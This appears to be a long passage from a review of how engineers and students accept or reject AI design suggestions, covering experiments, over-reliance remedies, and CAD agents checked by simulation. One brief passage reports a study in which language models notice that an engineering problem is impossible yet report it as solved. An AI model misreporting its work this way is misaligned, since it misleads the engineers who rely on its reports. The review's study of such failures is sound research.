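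With the good AI, the average student would have done far better by accepting everything it suggested. Skill matters little in that case, and the students' skill was not significantly related to their final scores. With the bad AI, more skilled students scored higher (a correlation of 0.33). Students who were more confident in themselves also relied less on the bad AI and, after the first few problems, tended to score higher.

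Chong and colleagues conclude that the students were overconfident, but their comparison exaggerates the gap between confidence and skill. They report skill as 0.18 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores of −36 and −34 on a scale from −100 to 100 should convert to 0.32 and 0.33. Average self-confidence was still higher, between 0.39 and 0.49, but the two scales don't measure the same thing, because a student who answers "neutral" when asked how good they are at designing trusses is not claiming to get half of the problems right.

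The students also rated the AI after every problem. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, reports that their confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. Nandy and colleagues, describing the same experiment, add that confidence started high and fell quickly with the AI that performed badly. An AI that starts badly may therefore lose users before it improves.

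Students' self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy changed, even when the AI got better. Students may have felt worse about their own ability when compared with an AI that had suddenly improved. But every student's AI changed after problem 20, with no control group, so tiredness or a long run of lost points could also explain some of the fall.

### Taking the blame for the AI's mistakes

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes how people who accept a bad AI suggestion often blame themselves, rather than the AI, when the design fails. They lose confidence in themselves, rely more on the same AI, and get more bad results.

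The evidence for this cycle comes mainly from chess. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined how people's confidence affected whether they took an AI's advice. In the chess task, a poor AI lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that self-confidence drove whether they accepted or rejected its suggestions.

The cycle has much weaker support in design than in chess. Among truss students with the bad AI, those with less self-confidence did rely on it more. But this was already true of the confidence they reported before the first problem, so lost points can't be the whole explanation. Nandy and colleagues also report that individual decisions in the truss experiment showed the opposite pattern from chess: students were less likely to accept a suggestion when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI.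 The two truss findings address different questions, since the first compares students with each other and the second concerns single decisions.

The truss students wrongly blamed themselves even though they got feedback after every problem. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that the students drew flawed conclusions from this feedback about both the AI and themselves. One likely reason is that the points applied only to the final choice. A student who rejected the AI's suggestion and lost five points learned that their own change was bad, but not whether the AI's would have been better. Bracket participants got even less feedback, just the number of correct choices they had made in four practice pairs. They still estimated the AI's accuracy closely, perhaps because they could often see for themselves which bracket was better.

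Hu and colleagues (2024) had each participant design a truss with two AI agents and gave all three an equal vote on every change, so the person did not have the final say. A single agent that was often wrong made the team's results significantly worse. Participants didn't mind much when the agents outvoted them, as long as the result was good. Their self-confidence was again an unreliable guide, since it did not consistently rise or fall according to whether the team's choice was better than their own.

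### Strong teams and weak teams

Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, studied teams whose members worked apart, some with help from a deep-learning AI. The researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved the early results of low-performing teams, but it hurt high-performing teams both before and after the change.

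According to the Carnegie Mellon summary, AI-assisted teams designing truss bridges started ahead of the other teams but later drew level or fell behind. The summary attributes the strong teams' losses to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, which created an "illusion of success". Nandy and colleagues also mention that teams that started following the advice often stopped exploring designs for themselves.

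These explanations are plausible, but a simpler one would also fit. If an AI's suggestions are about as good as an average team's ideas, following them will raise a weak team's results and lower a strong team's, even if nobody feels overloaded. In that case, a better AI would help more of the strong teams. But if overload is the main problem, a better AI might not help strong teams much, because they would still have to read and discuss its suggestions.

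A later experiment used AI agents as full team members. Carnegie Mellon University describes a contest to design a fleet of delivery drones on HyForm, an online platform for research on design teams. Teams of five people competed against teams of three people and two AI agents. Halfway through, the researchers drastically changed the problem in ways the agents couldn't see, so the people on the mixed teams had to compensate for agents still working on the old problem.

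Xu, Hong and colleagues report in *Adaptation Through Communication* that the mixed teams performed about as well as the all-human ones after the change, but had more trouble coordinating and communicating. A company would find it attractive if three people working with agents could match five people. But the result doesn't show that the three people judged the agents' proposals well, since good agents could have made up for some poor decisions.

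Other research suggests that teams working with AI can coordinate well. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* describes a large experiment in which AI assistance improved coordination and communication, provided the AI had a suitable interface. In that experiment the AI assisted a human team, whereas in the contest two AI agents replaced people whom the others could have told about the change.

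### Does AI help less with harder problems?

*When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) also used HyForm, but with people working alone. The analysis covered 70 students from US universities, 37 of whom had AI help. Each student had two 20-minute sessions to design drones for five levels of increasingly difficult requirements. One first-level task required a drone that could fly at least 20 miles. A fourth-level task required one that could fly at least 18 miles at 10 mph or more, carry at least 15 pounds and cost no more than $4,000.

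The AI suggested drones similar to the student's current design, each the best on a single measure: range, speed, payload or cost. A recurrent neural network, an older type of model for sequences, had generated the drones in advance. Students who received these suggestions submitted more varied designs and more drones that met the second and third levels. Nobody met the fifth level, and only one student in each group met all the first four.

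Song and colleagues conclude that AI help is most useful for moderately difficult problems. Their quality scores, calculated as range times speed times payload divided by cost, don't clearly support this. Students with AI help scored higher at the third level (Cohen's d = 0.66) and by about the same margin at the fourth (d = 0.68). The second result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), which makes it less certain but doesn't mean the advantage was smaller.

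The number of drones meeting each level's requirements is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Measured by r, another measure of effect size, the AI's advantage fell from 0.61 at the third level to 0.18 at the fourth. The paper gives a p-value of 0.036 for the fourth level, but its reported test statistic of 1.049 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29. The AI may have helped less at the fourth level because each suggestion excelled on one measure, while most of that level's requirements covered all four measures.

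The experiment measured what people produced, so it can't show how often they accepted bad suggestions or refused good ones. It does show that students with AI help spent a larger share of their actions evaluating and managing drones, and a smaller share adjusting the sizes of parts, than students without it. The two groups found the work about equally demanding, with average workload scores of 55 with AI and 59 without.

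### Practitioners who doubt the optimiser

Experiments with students provide little evidence about whether practising engineers would use an AI's design at all. In *It's the Journey Not the Destination*, Vincalek, Walton and Evans (2020) surveyed 23 people about genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary search. Nine were students, and most of the rest were engineers or managers. Of the 18 who answered a question about whether they trusted designs from automated optimisation, 13 expressed doubt and three said they trusted them. Yet 12 of 18 thought an algorithm could help their own design process.

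The survey answers don't establish that this kind of distrust is under-reliance, though people often cite it as such. Some of the doubters wanted to check the results by hand or test them in the real world, which is sensible for a part that has to carry a load. Respondents saw no designs, so they had no chance to reject a good one. The sample was also small, and seven respondents had a professional connection to one of the researchers.

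Based on what engineers said in a survey, Vincalek and colleagues conclude that engineers want to understand how an algorithm reached its result, and that this matters more for trust than good results do. When Nandy and colleagues gave people an example to explain each suggestion, their choices did not measurably change, although a single example explains much less than the surveyed engineers wanted.

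### When a company requires reliance

Professionals can't always choose how much to rely on an AI. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 designers at an online advertising company that had used an AI to score its designs for more than four years. The system, which the paper calls AdScoreAI, predicts how well an advertisement will perform, partly from past clicks and purchases, and gives a single score without explaining it.

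The company requires every new advertisement to score higher than the best-performing one in the client's current campaign. Designers call this a "win", and they have to revise a design that "loses" until it wins. They typically submit about nine designs a day, or one every 50 minutes. They also judge the quality themselves, but no other designer normally reviews the work before it goes to the sales department.

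Under this rule, designers could rely on the AI without trusting it. One designer recalled the AI giving high marks to a picture of an exploding Earth in a campaign for women, and asked how anyone could trust it, but still had to beat the baseline. Another accepted any winning score because "there's no time". An acceptance rate from this company would therefore mostly measure whether people followed the rule.

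All but two of the designers complained about the time they spent making small adjustments to get a win. Such adjustments can raise the score without improving the advertisement. Suppose a designer tries ten versions that are no better than the baseline, and each has a 10% chance of winning because of an error in the AI's prediction. If those errors are independent, the chance that at least one version wins is

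1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65.

Similar versions often share the same errors, so the real chance would usually be lower. But under the rule, the designer will submit whichever version wins, whether it is a better advertisement or just got a lucky score. One designer noted that nearly all finished advertisements beat the baseline score, but some later performed worse than the advertisement they were supposed to beat.

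The designers could also see how their advertisements performed in public, feedback that was missing from the bracket and truss experiments. One designer at first tried to score as far above the baseline as possible, but after seeing the results decided that a very high score might not matter much and began aiming only to pass. This may have been a reasonable correction, but Ogawa and colleagues did not compare scores with results, so we can't tell from the interviews.

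Several designers valued the AI because it helped them choose quickly between options and gave them the confidence to propose bold ideas. Some found it more objective than their own taste, particularly when designing for people unlike themselves. Designers could also tell the sales team that an image had a winning score instead of explaining why they had chosen it. One designer saw this as a disadvantage for designers who can't explain their choices. The interviewees may have been careful about what they said, because a manager had selected all 12 of them and some of the researchers worked for the company that had developed the AI.

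### Language models and CAD agents

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure how engineers accept or reject physical designs from language models or CAD agents. The most direct recent evidence comes from software. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in a coding agent's work, and people fixed fewer than half of them. Similar mistakes could be harder to catch in a bracket, because an engineer may need a long simulation or a physical test to find a weak joint, while a programmer can run code within seconds. Nobody seems to have tested this.

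*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) is a small study in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, recommended the next part of a gear train. One participant who knew little about gears said, "I am going to trust the AI", and took its top pick. An experienced gear designer did the same. When the model rated all the possible placements as equally likely, his experience should have been most useful, but he became indecisive and frustrated instead of using his own judgement.

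Experience didn't reliably protect people in the other studies either. In the bracket experiment, people who said they knew more about structural mechanics were not significantly more accurate. Vincalek and colleagues found similar doubts about optimisers among the students, engineers and managers they surveyed. At the advertising company, one of the most experienced designers was also among those who trusted the AI least. None of these studies had enough experts to show whether experience makes people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or only changes how many they accept.

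*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports a survey of software engineers in which about half said they often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues. Senior engineers did so noticeably less than others. Most respondents at every level of seniority were cautious about using the output without reviewing it. Frequent use is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, although people may review less carefully than they claim.

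Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to develop ideas for new products alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Unlike many technical designs, however, these ideas did not have to pass physical tests such as load tests. The researchers measured the quality of the work and did not plant bad suggestions to see whether participants would catch them.

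*Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative*, a study of design teams, cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI brought clearer gains when the task was to create content. In decision-making tasks, the gains were smaller, and the combination could do worse than the best individual. An AI might therefore help an engineer come up with more bracket designs without helping them choose the right one.

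Agents can also leave engineers with less to compare against than the older aids did. A truss aid suggested one change at a time, which a student could compare with their own choice. An agent may return a finished part with a report that it meets the brief, and the engineer has no second option to compare it with. According to *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), current models can notice that an engineering problem has no solution and still report it as solved. The study did not test how engineers respond to such reports, but an engineer may miss the contradiction unless they check the brief itself.

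## Ways to help people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones

A remedy for over-reliance is useful only if people still accept good suggestions. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on tasks such as classifying pictures or choosing meals, which take seconds and have known right answers. The results apply to engineering only if engineers can check a design, have time to do so, and later find out whether it worked.

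### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One method is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. An engineer who has already chosen one bracket will notice if the tool recommends another, and then has a reason to look again. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test of such features, found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People tended to do better with interfaces they liked less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking as much.

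Having people answer before they see an AI's suggestion gives limited protection against bad suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people compared 20 pairs of meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, choosing a meal from each pair before and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who had first picked the right meal abandoned it 94 of 203 times (46%). When the AI was right, people who had first picked the wrong meal corrected it 200 of 481 times (42%). They were about as willing to switch to a wrong suggestion as to a right one. Everyone chose before seeing the suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without a first answer.

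People are much more likely to stick to their first answer when they are sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people disagreed with an AI 206 times. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. This pattern helps if confident people tend to be right, but in the truss experiments, designers' confidence was a poor guide to their skill.

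Having people form an opinion before they see advice can also make good advice less effective. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion at all. This can protect people from misleading summaries, but it would also reduce the influence of accurate ones.

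None of these experiments involved engineering. An engineer could write down a rough expectation before the run, such as the bracket's weight, instead of designing a whole bracket to compare with the tool's. If the engineer expects 200 g and gets 600 g, that is a reason to recheck the loads. This check is untested, but it might have helped the Fusion users who accidentally applied the full force to every bolt hole.

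### Questions about an AI's plan

Agents often show a plan before they start work, and an engineer who catches a wrong step in it can save hours of simulation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

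One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to continue.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults. They missed significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if questions, but did not differ significantly from the control group, so the paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" needs qualifying. There was no sign that the assumptions question made people reject more sound plans. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although those questions produced the highest over-reliance.

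A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It shows the assumptions group with less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also exactly reverses the order of the four groups, and it shows faulty plans as easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. The simplest explanation is that this analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, the assumptions group did judge plans better than the control group, but the paper doesn't resolve this.

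For a bracket, a similar question might be, "How does the agent assume the load is divided between the bolt holes?" An engineer can answer that from the plan and the brief without waiting for a test. But the question has to target the right assumption. In the experiment, a language model wrote multiple-choice options for each step, and an engineering tool that did the same could leave out the assumption that matters.

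### Showing how sure the AI is

If an AI's suggestions are more often wrong when its confidence is low, showing that confidence should help people decide which suggestions to check. The confidence figures first have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the suggestions marked "80%" are right.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people to look for skin cancer in 15 images. The AI was right about 12 of them. People gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the model's raw percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of those 72.

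Only the frequency format made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident, but it did not measurably reduce over-reliance. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 44% of the time with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency format. These differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

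A confidence display also can't help much when the AI is confidently wrong. The model called one cancer benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had classified that image correctly on their own.

People can misread a display even when the figures are good. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users judged uncertainty by the peak or trough of a prediction interval instead of its width. Suppose a tool predicts that a shelf bracket will break at a load between 480 and 620 newtons. An engineer who looks only at the upper figure may accept the bracket, although it could break below the required 500 newtons. A message such as "may fail below 500 N, run a full simulation" would be harder to misread.

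Vague warnings can make people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research which found that hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the AI's two best answers on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant. The researchers interpret the gap as over-reliance, though the display did no measurable harm on the questions the AI got wrong. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. An engineer could similarly measure the clearance around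 each bolt before seeing the tool's assessment of the whole bracket.

Calibration is hard in engineering because it requires many outcomes. A company that has load-tested only ten brackets designed by a tool can hardly tell whether the tool is right 80% or 95% of the time.

### Explanations

Explanations should let people see whether the AI's reasoning is sound, but they often just make its answers more persuasive. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 images with help from an AI that identified 7 correctly. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, two similar images from the AI's training data, or both.

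The table's two middle columns cover only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Final accuracy covers all 12 images.

| Explanation | Did not adopt the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 11% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted parts | 67% | 16% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 51% | 21% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50% | 27% | 63.4% |

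None of the explanations worked better than advice alone. The combined explanations made people more willing to accept correct suggestions, but also more than doubled the share of their own correct answers that they gave up. By a rough calculation from these averages, d′, which measures how well people tell good suggestions from bad, falls from 1.0 without an explanation to 0.6 with the combined explanations. The percentages are averages across participants, and the researchers entered 50% for anyone who had no relevant cases.

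One likely reason is that people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't check its content. This may happen in design too. One user of Niwa and colleagues' design optimiser said that when a suggestion was unexpected, "having an explanation made it easier to accept." That helps if the suggestion is right, but the study didn't include deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether explanations made those easier to accept as well.

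Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the maze. Mazes suit this remedy because following a proposed route is easier than finding one.

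Some engineering explanations could offer the same advantage. Suppose the arm of the shelf bracket is a plain rectangular bar, 20 mm wide and 6 mm deep, with the 500-newton load 100 mm from the wall. The greatest bending stress is

6 × force × length / (width × depth²) = 6 × 500 × 100 / (20 × 6²) ≈ 417 MPa.

A common aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, starts to bend permanently at about 275 MPa, so an engineer who sees the dimensions of a bracket that is too weak can reject it within a minute. A note saying that the arm is slim to save weight would not help, because it would be equally true of a good bracket and a bad one. Irregular shapes from a topology optimiser are harder to check by hand, so the engineer may still need a simulation even when the explanation is clear.

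### Paying people to think

People may also accept bad suggestions because checking isn't worth their time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A person who cares only about the expected payoff will accept if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

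Suppose an engineer gains 60 points for a right answer, loses 40 for a wrong one, and spends effort worth 10 points when solving the problem without the tool. That effort is 10/100 = 0.10 of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so an engineer who would be right 90% of the time will accept suggestions from any tool that is right at least 80% of the time. Accepting suggestions from a tool that is right less than 90% of the time is over-reliance, even though the engineer knows both accuracies exactly. A bonus for solving the problem correctly without the tool would remove this bias if it equaled the effort divided by the engineer's accuracy (10/0.90, or about 11 points).

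An experiment tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the picture themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the picture themselves when the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus on uncertain pictures |
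|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Final accuracy where the AI was better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Final accuracy where people were better | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer less often, even on pictures where the AI was better. This looks like under-reliance, but accuracy on those pictures rose, partly because people could look at the AI's answer, choose to solve the picture themselves, and then enter the same answer to collect the bonus. Some admitted doing this. Self-solved answers that matched the AI's were most common with a bonus on every picture (45%, compared with 17% without a bonus), though some must have been honest agreement.

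The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the paper suggests. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% with the targeted bonus (Cohen's d = 0.09). The paper reports a t-statistic of 5.04 for this difference, but with 60 people per group, an effect that small would ordinarily give about 0.5, and significance usually requires about 2. The gain where people were better than the AI (d = 0.25) would give about 1.4, which also falls short. The drop in acceptance is large enough to remain significant by the same calculation. People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and finished fewer pictures.

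In engineering, a bonus for rejecting suggestions would encourage people to reject good bracket designs. A bonus for finding faults that a later test confirms would be safer, but it would not reward finding faults that appear only after years of use. Giving engineers time to check may be simpler, since it makes checking easier. The advertising designers who had to beat an AI's score about every 50 minutes had little time to question the score.

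### Six kinds of help compared

After the second choice in the meal experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each person one of six kinds of help and let them choose again. There were 18 people in each group:

- a written explanation
- a picture with the foods labelled
- the AI's confidence, with an estimate of how likely the person was to be right
- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's
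- questions about how the meals affect blood sugar
- a chart of the person's and the AI's past accuracy

Confidence figures have the most consistent support. They significantly improved accuracy, and the researchers report that people got better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

The results for the other kinds of help are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. It first reports that the questions significantly improved people's ability to tell when to follow the AI, and later that the questions reduced it. The text also attributes a significant loss of trust to the questions, while the results table attributes the same loss to the accuracy chart.

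Even the result for confidence figures is uncertain. No group chose a third time without help, so some of the improvement could have come from having another chance to think. The task was also to choose between two meals when the right answer was known, so the result would apply more directly to choosing between two tested brackets than to designing a new one.

### Questioning a design instead of supplying one

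An AI can also help engineers reason about their own designs. *Con-Struct* (Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy, 2025) tested this with 24 people. Most were students, and half had some mechanical engineering experience. Each person designed a beam and an L-shaped bracket by moving joints and removing bars, aiming to use no more than half of the available material while keeping the greatest deflection below a limit. The screen showed both values after every change.

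Twelve people worked alone, and twelve worked with an agent based on GPT-4o, a vision-language model. The agent received pictures of the person's design, its stresses and an optimised solution, with instructions not to reveal the solution. It asked questions such as why adding a joint at the centre had changed the deflection, and people had to reply before they could continue designing. They could also ask for advice, and the agent often suggested where to add or trim material, so the experiment tested questions and suggestions together.

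| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Met both targets for the beam | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Met both targets for the bracket | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Average number of resets | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Time spent designing the beam | 13.1 min | 8.6 min |
| Correct answers in a ten-question test | 6.17 | 5.92 |

The researchers found no significant difference in design performance between people with the agent and people without it. People with the agent spent some of their time talking to it, which left less time to design and may have held them back. They started over far less often, made fewer changes per minute on the beam, and reported less mental effort on things unrelated to the problem. The researchers interpret this as more deliberate design, though people may also have paused because the agent interrupted them.

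The ten-question test is the most relevant to judging an AI's proposals. In each question, participants chose which of two structures of equal mass would deflect less. People who had used the agent did no better than the other group, and both groups scored only slightly above the five correct answers expected from guessing. The agent users explained their choices with more technical terms, such as "load transfer", and fewer of them said they were unsure. With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance, but it would be a bad result if a tool meant to improve judgement made people sound more certain without making them more accurate.

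Vyas and colleagues didn't measure over-reliance. The agent sometimes misread the stress plots or suggested removing bars that the structure needed. Some participants admitted skimming its replies for the joint numbers and ignoring the reasoning, though at least one told the agent that its suggestion was wrong. The live display made such mistakes fairly easy to catch, because people could try a suggestion and immediately see whether the deflection rose. An engineer whose part takes two hours to simulate could not test the agent's advice so quickly.

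## Checking the finished design and taking responsibility for it

Picking one bracket from twenty candidates doesn't show that it will hold the shelf. Before making a part, a company normally checks it in several ways, because each kind of check misses faults that another can catch. AI tools give checkers more designs to review, and someone still has to take responsibility for the ones that a factory makes.

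### Four kinds of check

Software checks a finished circuit board design against a list of rules. Electrical rule checks test for faults such as short circuits and unconnected pins, and design-rule checks test the physical layout for problems such as copper traces that are too close together. These checks miss a wrong connection that breaks no rule. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a controller chip's reset pin. Software can confirm that the pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit the chip's manufacturer specifies. If nobody notices the error until the factory has made the board, a new version typically costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months.

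To find such a mistake, a reviewer has to compare each connection with the component's datasheet, which can run to over 100 pages. Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which sells a system of language-model agents that does a first pass of this check. The agents fetch the datasheets and check related components together several times, and another agent reconciles the answers. A typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes. The paper gives no detection rates, so a buyer can't tell how many wrong connections the system misses or how many correct ones it flags.

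The usual check for a mechanical part is finite element analysis. The program divides the part into many small pieces, or elements, which meet at points called nodes, and solves

K u = f,

where f lists the forces on the nodes, u is how far each node moves, and K describes the stiffness of all the elements together. The program then works out the stress in each element from how much it has deformed. This would catch a bracket with a neck too thin for its 500-newton load. It would miss a mistake in the load itself. If the engineer puts the 500 newtons halfway along the arm instead of at its outer end, the greatest bending stress comes out at half its true value, and a weak bracket may pass.

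A prototype can reveal problems that nobody thought to model, such as a screwdriver that won't fit behind the bracket. It is much less likely to reveal a fault that affects only some copies. If one printed bracket in 20 has a hidden crack, a test of a single bracket has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The company would need to test 59 brackets for a 95% chance of finding a cracked one, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

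Human reviewers can question the brief, for example by asking why an outdoor shelf has a bracket made of steel that rusts. But they are poor at catching faults that aren't visible. In the tests by Son and colleagues, a CAD agent's spacecraft panel was far too heavy, at about 70 kg per square metre. The corrected version weighed 4.2 kg per square metre and had much the same outer shape. A person comparing pictures of the two would have had little chance of telling which was acceptable.

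### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Researchers have often graded CAD generators by how closely their output matches a reference shape. One common measure is intersection over union:

IoU = volume that both shapes fill / volume that at least one of them fills.

A score of 1 means that the shapes are identical. Suppose the shelf bracket's wall plate measures 100 by 60 by 6 mm and has two 8 mm bolt holes. A generator makes the same plate but puts both holes 10 mm from where they should be. Each hole has a volume of about 302 mm³, so the two plates differ only by four small cylinders:

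IoU = (36,000 − 4 × 302) / 36,000 ≈ 0.97.

The plate scores 97% but doesn't fit the holes in the wall. A simpler version of the measure, which compares only the boxes that enclose the two shapes, would give this plate a perfect score.

The measure also penalises good designs that look different. Many brackets could hold the shelf, but only those close to the chosen reference would score well. Son and colleagues make both objections and give the example of an off-road vehicle frame that could match its reference closely even though one of its tubes would buckle at a quarter of its rated load.

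### Giving simulation results to CAD agents

Son and colleagues therefore graded their agents on whether their designs met requirements. Their benchmark, Hephaestus-CCX, has 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies, each with limits on quantities such as stress, deflection and mass. After each attempt, a program outside the agent's control simulates the design and reports which requirements it failed.

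One round of this feedback raised the average share of requirements met by 13.4 percentage points, but only one of the 400 revised designs met them all. In the longest run, which used OpenAI's since-replaced GPT-5.5, the share rose from 38.8% after two attempts to 60.5% after ten. Much of the later improvement came after the reports began to include how far a design had missed each limit and under which load. That run produced the nine designs mentioned earlier that met every requirement. The average share overstates the agents' success, because nobody should drive a vehicle whose frame meets only 60% of its requirements.

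Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, built a similar system with four agents. One plans the part, one writes the CAD code, one inspects the geometry and one runs the simulation. Their benchmark takes 20 load cases, such as a small arch bridge, and varies each one across five sizes and five levels of force, which gives 500 problems. The agents aim for a safety factor between 2 and 5, where

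safety factor = yield strength / greatest stress.

A part with a factor below 1 would bend permanently, and one with a factor of 10 contains a lot of unnecessary material.

With simulation feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) fell within the target range. When the agents could judge the parts only by appearance, 6 of 27 did (22.2%). The samples are small, and the shares reported for the four individual models, 56% to 73%, are hard to reconcile with a total as low as 59%, but the improvement is large by either count. Most of the failures without simulation were overbuilt parts, so the feedback saved material more often than it prevented breakage.

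A part in the target range could still break other rules. Depending on the model, between 9% and 86% of the designs extended outside the permitted space. In both systems, people wrote the load cases and pass marks. Simulation can stop an agent from handing over a part that fails a test, but only if someone has thought of that test.

### An AI design that outside reviewers approved

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The researchers submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. After some refinements, the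 society granted Approval in Principle, which covers the concept but not the detailed design. The researchers report that the foundation uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a comparable one designed by people.

The agent treats a design as ready once its internal scorer gives it at least 85 out of 100. The approved design scored 91, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the scorer faithfully predicts professional judgement, but one approval can't establish that. They submitted only their highest-scoring design, so nobody knows whether the society would have approved one that scored 70, or rejected another that scored 91. Steel use and cost also make up 55% of the score, and a low-cost foundation isn't necessarily safe.

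Much of the checking remains to be done. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the effects of breaking waves will ultimately require tests in a wave basin or simulations that take a great deal of computing. The agent also doesn't produce welding plans or inspection schedules, and people remain responsible for detailed design and construction.

### When one agent supervises another

An AI can also do some of the supervision during design. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026), in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, tested this in March on the design of a battery pack. The title refers to a "Ralph Wiggum loop", programmers' name for an agent that keeps trying until an outside check passes. The pack had to supply 400 volts and at least 48 amps, stay at or below 60°C, and fit in a given box. The goal was to maximize its capacity, which had to be at least 50 amp-hours (Ah).

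The researchers compared three arrangements, all using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, a plain loop, the agent proposed a pack, received the results of a numerical check, and tried again. In the second, the agent also had instructions to monitor its progress and consider alternatives. In the third, a separate agent judged whether the work was improving or stalling, identified the main obstacle, and suggested a strategy.

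| | Plain loop | Agent monitors itself | Second agent supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid final design | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average capacity | 72 Ah | 106 Ah | 141 Ah |
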